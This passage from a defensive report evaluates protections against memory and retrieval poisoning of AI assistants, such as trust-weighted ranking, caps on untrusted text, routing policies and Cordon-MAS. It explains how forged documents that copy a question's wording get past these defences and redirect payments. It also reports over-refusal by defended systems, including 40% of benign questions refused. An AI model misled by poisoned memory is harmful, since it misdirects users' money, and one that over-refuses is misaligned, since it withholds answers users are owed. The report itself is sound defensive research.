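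Patil defines independence more loosely. An IRS publication and a Federal Register notice count as independent because they are separate publication channels, even if both copy the figure from the same decision. Comparing them is enough to detect a change to one of the copies, but not an error in the original. Under Louck's definition, the two would probably count as one source. Before a company counts confirmations, it has to decide whether it is trying to catch altered copies or wrong originals.

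The formal proof covers a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement for two confirmations. A program checked all 3,270 states this model can reach. It also checked that no single step can take the model from a safe state to an unsafe one. Louck argues by hand that this remains true for any number of memories and sessions, but no program has verified that argument.

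The monitor must also know which stored item supplied the account number. This is easy if the agent copies the number from a labelled field, but much harder if it assembles the number from several fragments while reasoning. Louck leaves the harder case for future work.

The guarantee covers only actions, which is its biggest limit for an assistant that just answers questions. TMA-NM lets an untrusted memory influence an answer, although it shows where the memory came from. If a clerk asks for the supplier's account number, reads the forger's number on the screen and makes the payment by hand, the monitor has no agent action to block.

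When two trusted sources aren't available, the system falls back on the user to approve the payment, and Louck doesn't know how often this would happen in a real company. If it happens many times a day, users may come to approve payments as readily as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands.

### When a small preference for trusted text does nothing

Ranking by trust seems gentler than refusing documents, because everything stays in the store and trusted items simply get a head start. Karunanidhi tested this in Aegis after its content screening had let in all 360 false entries. Aegis ranks a memory $m$ for a question $q$ by

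$$\text{score}(m) = w_s\,\mathrm{sim}(q,m) + w_t\,\tau(m) + \text{other terms},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity between the question and the memory, $\tau$ is the trust value of the memory's channel, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the weights. The other terms cover such things as the memory's age. An untrusted memory has $\tau = 0$, and one from the user's ordinary conversations has $\tau = 0.7$.

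Suppose the other terms are equal. The trusted memory then has a head start of $0.7\,w_t$, and the untrusted one overtakes it only if its similarity is higher by more than

$$\text{trust margin} = \frac{w_t \times 0.7}{w_s}.$$

In the version Aegis shipped, $w_t$ was 0.15 and $w_s$ was 0.60, so the margin was $0.15 \times 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175$. The false entries reused the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence. The margin was too small to offset this advantage, which was nearly twice as large. Karunanidhi then raised $w_t$ to 0.35 and lowered $w_s$ to 0.45, which increased the margin to 0.544.

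| Store and setting | Trust margin | Accuracy | Poison in retrieved text | Poison ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean store | n/a | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned, no trust ranking | 0 | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned, shipped setting | 0.175 | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Poisoned, raised setting | 0.544 | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

With the shipped setting, the system answered 38 of the 120 questions correctly, compared with 36 without any trust ranking, a difference that chance easily explains. Karunanidhi admits choosing the setting by intuition, although the calculation takes three lines. Raising the setting improved accuracy, but it was still far below the accuracy with the clean store.

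### When a large preference hides the answer

In that experiment, only the false entries had the untrusted label, so the label identified exactly which entries to avoid. Karunanidhi therefore built two more stores. In one, about a fifth of the harmless material was also labelled untrusted. The raised setting still increased accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. But none of that harmless material contained an answer, so ranking it lower also removed distractions. Karunanidhi treats 0.700 as an upper bound on the benefit.

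The other store contained no poison, and the answers were in its untrusted entries. Accuracy fell from 0.858 without trust ranking to 0.042 with the raised setting, because the search returned none of the evidence for any of the 120 questions. In 96% of its replies, the assistant said it couldn't answer.

Few real stores would have all their answers in untrusted entries. But Karunanidhi argues that the loss grows in proportion to the share that do. If 10% of the questions depended on untrusted evidence, expected accuracy would be about

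$$0.9 \times 0.858 + 0.1 \times 0.042 \approx 0.776.$$

The company would lose about eight percentage points every day, whether or not anyone attacked. An attacker could also use the setting to hide genuine information by getting it to arrive through an untrusted channel.

If a supplier really has changed banks and emails a letter saying so, the letter might be labelled untrusted while the old registration form counts as internal. The assistant would then find only the old form and confidently give the payments clerk the number of a closed account, which could be worse than giving no answer.

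The raised setting seems to have removed genuine text more readily than poison. It removed every piece of genuine untrusted evidence, but in the original attack poison still made up 8.8% of the retrieved text, or about 1.3 of the 15 places. The two results come from different stores, though the questions were the same. The difference is probably because the planted entries copied the question's wording, while people who mention a fact in passing don't know what someone will later ask.

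Karunanidhi concludes that no value of the trust weight would work, because a weight large enough to beat an attacker who can choose the wording would also exclude honest untrusted text, whose similarity scores are usually lower. The argument is plausible, but the experiment tested only two ratios of $w_t$ to $w_s$, the shipped 0.25 and a raised 0.78. Beating an advantage of 0.32 takes a ratio of at least 0.46, so a ratio of 0.5 might have done so while keeping some of the honest evidence. However, it would have left little margin against an attacker who tried several wordings and used the best one.

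### A cap on untrusted text

Karunanidhi proposes capping the number of retrieved places that untrusted text can fill, instead of lowering its score. With 15 places and a cap of three, at least 12 would be left for trusted memories, however closely the poisoned text matched the question. The system would also reserve some places for untrusted text, so a letter that held the only correct answer could still appear. No one, including Karunanidhi, seems to have tested this.

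A cap of three would not have affected the original attack, which filled only three places, but a cap of one would have removed two of the three false entries. The remaining entry could still mislead the model, as the attacks with a single planted document show, but the model would be more likely to receive trusted evidence that contradicted it.

A cap of one also makes untrusted documents compete for a single place. If the supplier's genuine letter and the forged notice both arrived by email, the forgery would probably take that place, because the forger can copy the question clerks usually ask into the notice. Some questions also need evidence from several conversations, which can't all fit in one place.

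The cap also depends on correct labels. A forged notice that had become an "agent summary" with a trusted label wouldn't count towards the cap, so Karunanidhi recommends combining it with labels fixed when an item arrives, as in Louck's design. A first test of the cap should be cheap, since the runs on the two additional stores cost \$11.22 in model charges.

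## How should the checks be combined, and how can their value be measured?

A company should run the checks that take little time or computing power on every document, and reserve human review for items that could do serious harm and can't be settled by consulting a record. It needs several measures to judge the result, because rejecting every document would stop every attack but also keep out everything useful.

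### A routing policy

One workable policy has five steps:

1. Identify the source. The software records the channel, the account that submitted the item and a hash of the exact text. It refuses anything from an account with no right to submit to this store.
2. Screen the content. Programs look for instructions to the model, passwords, and differences between the page and its extracted text. They refuse clear attacks and pass doubtful items to a person.
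3. Compare the claims with authoritative records, such as the supplier register or the list of signed policies. Each claim agrees with a record, conflicts with one, or has no record to compare it with.
4. Score the harm that would follow if the assistant repeated a false claim.
5. Approve the item, refuse it or send it to a person. For items that passed the screening, the decision depends on the results of steps 3 and 4:

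| Possible harm | Claims agree with a record | No record covers them | Claims conflict with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Approve | Approve, and audit a sample | Ask the document's owner |
| High | Approve | Send to one expert | Send to two approvers |

The forged bank notice arrives from the supplier's own email account, so it passes step 1. It contains no instructions, so it passes step 2. In step 3 its account number conflicts with the register, and in step 4 it scores high because it could redirect payments. Two people therefore have to approve it, and one of them phones the supplier on the number in the register. A genuine change of bank details would go through the same steps.

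The holiday calendar comes from the personnel department's folder and contains nothing suspicious. Its public holidays match the government's list. No record covers the company's own closing days, but a wrong date would probably do no worse than send somebody to a locked office. The software approves the calendar within seconds, and an auditor may look at it later.

A forger who knew this policy would put the new account number in the calendar's footer. The software therefore has to score each claim rather than the type of document, and it should send the whole calendar to a human reviewer if it contains a single payment detail. This check fails when the software doesn't recognise a claim, as Patil's program failed to recognise "\$15.5K".

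### Forcepoint's risk score

Forcepoint, the security firm behind the fake travel provider scenario, has published a points system for an agent's memories. The system, described by its researcher Faizan in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, adds 30 points each for phrases such as "from now on" and for a contact or vendor the organisation has never dealt with. A contradiction with an existing memory adds 40. Any change to a sensitive category, such as banking details, adds 20 whatever the source. The source's reputation also counts, though Faizan assigns it no point value. The system can reject a high-scoring memory, quarantine it, ask the user to confirm it, or mark it as untrusted.

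These rules correctly give the forged notice more points (at least 60) than a calendar from the company wiki (none). But the system holds contradictory documents for "user confirmation", and the user may be a clerk who doesn't know which bank the supplier uses.

Faizan's demonstration code uses cruder rules. It adds 25 points for each of four word patterns and 25 if the user hasn't confirmed the memory. It blocks anything that reaches 50 and doesn't check for contradictions. Its scoring function gives "Please pay all invoices from 1 March into the account below" 25 points, so it passes. "Contact HR about booking leave" gets 50 because "contact" and "booking" are on one of the word lists, so the code would block a line that many holiday calendars contain.

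Faizan says the code is a proof of concept and not meant for production. Still, Forcepoint sells security products, and Faizan reports no error rates for either version. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes the proposal but does not independently test it. The list of signals is a sensible starting point, but a company would have to set the points by testing them on its own documents.

### How much checking a memory needs

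Step 4 scores an item before anyone knows what the assistant will use it for. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) that the need for checking depends on the action as well as the memory. In their example, an agent has a 60-day-old shipping address and is about to send either routine printed documents or something valuable. The address is equally reliable in both cases, but only the valuable parcel justifies asking the customer to confirm it.

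In their model, a check is worth its cost only if the result could change what the agent does. Suppose that one stored account number in a thousand is wrong, and that a payment to a wrong account loses the whole amount. Stopping a payment costs \$20 in delay. A phone call costs \$5 and gives the right result 90% of the time. The model then divides payments into three ranges:

| Payment | Best choice |
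|---|---|
| Up to about \$7,800 | Pay without calling |
| About \$7,800 to \$130,000 | Call, and pay only if the supplier confirms |
| Above about \$130,000 | Stop without calling |

For the largest payments, the call isn't worth making because too much risk would remain even after a confirmation. The company would need better evidence than one call can provide.

Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into a program, AMV-Guard, and tested it on 640 simulated cases, three times each. Their main measure of harm was 0% for AMV-Guard and 24% for a policy of verifying everything, whose checks also cost 62% more. Verifying everything probably did badly because some of the simulated checks were unreliable and some facts had no check. AMV-Guard allowed only 44% of the proposed actions, but these included all the safe ones. On a second measure, which Wang and colleagues call raw harm, AMV-Guard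 still scored 7%.

A gate can use the same idea by storing the harm score with each approved item. The assistant can then quote an account number without a fresh check but ask for one before it makes a large payment.

### What the screen sends to people

Suppose that 10,000 items arrive each day and 10 of them are poisoned. The screen flags 83.2% of poisoned items and 1.5% of sound ones, the two rates in the abstract of Karunanidhi's study of Aegis. The number of flagged items is

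$$10 \times 0.832 + 9{,}990 \times 0.015 \approx 8.3 + 149.9 \approx 158.$$

At three minutes each, people can review the flagged items in about eight hours, whereas reading all 10,000 items would take 500 hours. About one in 19 flagged items is poisoned.

The 1.5% comes from the deliberately difficult harmless sentences in NotInject and belongs to the first three stages alone. The full pipeline flagged 3.5% of those sentences, but 0.1% or less of ordinary text. The workload depends heavily on which rate applies:

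| Poisoned items flagged | Sound items flagged | Review time per day | Poisoned items that enter unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.2% | 1.5% | 7.9 hours | 1.7 |
| 83.2% | 3.5% | 17.9 hours | 1.7 |
| 83.2% | 0.1% | 55 minutes | 1.7 |
| None (plain false statements) | 1.5% | 7.5 hours | 10 |

The last row applies if the poisoned items are plain false statements, which Aegis never caught. People then spend the day on about 150 false alarms while all ten poisoned items enter the memory. The queue is only 5% shorter than before, so a manager who watched its length would not notice that the screen had stopped catching poisoned items.

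The sum also assumes that reviewers recognise every poisoned item they see. If they refuse only a share $c$ of them, the number that enter is

$$10\,(1 - 0.832\,c).$$

If $c$ is one half, 5.8 poisoned items get in each day. If reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, 8.9 would get in each day and the screening would achieve very little.

### Why miss rates don't multiply

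When checks are added, their miss rates can be multiplied only if their errors are independent. For example, if three independent checks each miss 20% of poisoned items, only $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ get past all three.

Suppose instead that half of the poisoned items contain instructions and half are plain false statements. Each check misses 20% of the instructions and all of the false statements, so its overall miss rate is 60%. Multiplying gives $0.6^3 \approx 22\%$ for three checks. The true figure is

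$$0.5 \times 0.2^3 + 0.5 \times 1 \approx 50\%,$$

and no number of further checks of this kind will bring it below half. Aegis is a real case, since Karunanidhi's false entries got past all four of its stages.

Using a different language model for each check helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows or contradicts. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

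$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth about 2.2, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%.

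Kohli's test contained no forged documents, and people disagreed about many of the items, so the correlation could be quite different for poisoning. But studies of other tasks have found similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so upgrading two screens to better models may reduce what each one misses but increase the overlap between their remaining misses.

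Checks protect a company more when they use different evidence. A lookup in the supplier register and a phone call to the supplier are unlikely to fail on the same notices as a model that reads the text, unless the forger has also changed the register. The company can measure the combined miss rate by running all the checks on the same test items and counting the items that every check misses.

### Random audits and second approvers

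In a random audit, people examine a sample of the items that the gate admitted without review. A daily audit of 100 items takes five hours. If the ten poisoned items a day are all plain false statements, the audit will include one of them about every ten days. Any particular forgery has a 1% chance of being sampled, so an audit is poor protection against it.

Audits are much better at estimating how much gets through. If auditors examine $n$ random items and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad items is below $3/n$. To show that fewer than one admitted item in 1,000 is bad, they would need about 3,000 clean results, or 150 hours at three minutes each. They would also have to check the claims against outside evidence, which takes longer. Auditing a sample of refused items is useful too, because otherwise the company may never learn what its software wrongly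 keeps out.

A company could test its reviewers by adding forged documents to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The software would have to keep these forgeries out of search even if a reviewer approves them.

A second approver reviews the item before it enters the memory, but this takes much more reviewer time. If 100 items a day are high-harm and each review takes ten minutes, having one approver per item takes about 17 hours a day, and a second doubles that. The routing table therefore requires two people only when a high-harm claim also conflicts with a record. To keep the two checks of the bank notice separate, the accountant could phone the supplier's finance office while the buyer who manages the contract asks their own contact there. Neither should see the other's verdict before reaching their own.

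### Limits on what unreviewed text can cause

Audits and second approvers rely on somebody noticing the forgery. Limiting how a document can be used can work even when nobody notices. In Louck's design, for example, an agent can't make a payment based on untrusted text alone.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, apply a limit to answers. Their system assumes that poisoned documents are already in the search results and never lets the model that writes the answer read a document. It divides the work among four agents:

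1. The Extractor reads the documents and turns each relevant statement into a claim card, which records such things as the subject, the relation, the object and the source.
2. The Auditor sees only the cards and scores each claim.
3. The Gate decides whether the accepted claims are enough to answer the question.
4. The Synthesizer writes the answer from the accepted claims.

The Auditor computes a claim's risk as

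$$R = I\,(1-S),$$

where $S$ is the share of claims from other documents about the same subject that agree with it, and $I$ is how much the answer would change without it. It rejects a claim if $R$ exceeds 0.65. The forged account number would score close to 1, because no other document supports it and the answer depends on it entirely. Unfortunately, the same is true of any genuine fact that appears in only one document, and company policies often state a rule only once.

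Yu and colleagues tested the system on five sets of 50 questions. With one planted document per question, the attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 27.5% for ordinary RAG and 14.3% for the best rival defence. Just telling a model to look for contradictions worked much less well. In a separate test on two of the sets, this lowered the rate only from 34% to 24%, because the model sometimes noticed a contradiction and gave the attacker's answer anyway.

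The drawback was that Cordon-MAS refused to answer 40% of questions when there was no attack, though the answers it did give were correct more often than those of ordinary RAG. The overall effect varied a lot between the three question sets for which Yu and colleagues scored correctness. The last column multiplies the share of questions it answered by the share of those answers that were correct.

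| Questions, with no attack | Ordinary RAG correct (%) | Cordon-MAS answered (%) | Cordon-MAS correct, of all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 46 | 74 | 64 |
| Natural Questions | 66 | 50 | 39 |
| MS MARCO (web searches) | 67 | 79 | 64 |

Overall, the paper reports 49% correct for Cordon-MAS and 53% for ordinary RAG. This comparison hides the loss on Natural Questions, and the 49% combines an answer rate measured on five sets with an accuracy measured on three.

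The protection is also less certain than it would seem from the 2.1% attack success rate. On SciFact, the success rate was 2.0% with one random sample of questions and 26.5% with another. It was 26% when the attackers planted five documents that presented the falsehood as a correction. When several planted documents supported one another, their claims got past the Auditor 70.3% of the time. The errors are again not independent, because one attacker wrote all the documents but the Auditor treats them as separate sources. The four agents also share one language model, so a claim that misleads the Extractor may mislead the Auditor too.

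### Seven measures for a gate

The Cordon-MAS results would look almost perfect if Yu and colleagues had published only the attack success rate. The table applies seven measures to a gate that admits nothing, to show how little readers can learn from that rate alone. In this example, the store starts empty and the assistant answers only from the store.

| Measure | What it records | Result if the gate admits nothing |
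|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of targeted questions that get the attacker's answer | 0%, a perfect score |
| Utility retained | Accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on the clean store | 0% |
| False refusals | Share of sound items that the gate keeps out | 100% |
| Refused answers | Share of questions that the assistant declines | 100% |
| Delay | Time before a sound item becomes searchable | Endless |
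| Exposure window | Time during which an unreviewed or harmful item is searchable | Zero, a perfect score |
| Reviewer hours | Time that people spend on reviews | Zero, a perfect score |

Real systems can come close to this. Before Yu and colleagues changed its prompts, Cordon-MAS answered only 4% to 14% of questions when there was no attack.

The most serious fault of the attack success rate is that it counts only the cases where the assistant accepts the planted false answer. Utility retained also reflects the cases where planted text pushes genuine evidence out of the search results, leaving the user with no answer or a different wrong one. In Karunanidhi's undefended test, the memory retained 35% of its utility, and the planted answers explained only part of the loss.

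The clean store in the denominator must be one without the gate. Otherwise, a gate that leaves the assistant with 5% accuracy, attacked or not, would appear to preserve 100% of its utility. A company can avoid this by asking the assistant the same questions in four conditions: clean and poisoned, each with and without the gate. Comparing the two clean runs shows how much the gate reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking.

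Evaluators should count false refusals separately for ordinary documents, harmless text that resembles an attack, and genuine updates. A gate may handle the first two well and still refuse nearly every genuine change of bank details. Evaluators should also distinguish correct "I don't know" answers, given when the store has no reliable evidence, from failures to answer when it does.

Delay and exposure need figures for the slowest cases as well as the median, as Wikipedia's queues do. The exposure figure should also include items that a reviewer wrongly approved.

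Reviewer hours are most useful when reported alongside the number of poisoned items that reviewers stopped. In the example of 10,000 items a day, reviewers who never make a mistake spend about 57 minutes for each poisoned item they catch. If the poisoned items are plain false statements, these reviewers spend seven and a half hours and catch none, so the company would do better to have them phone suppliers.
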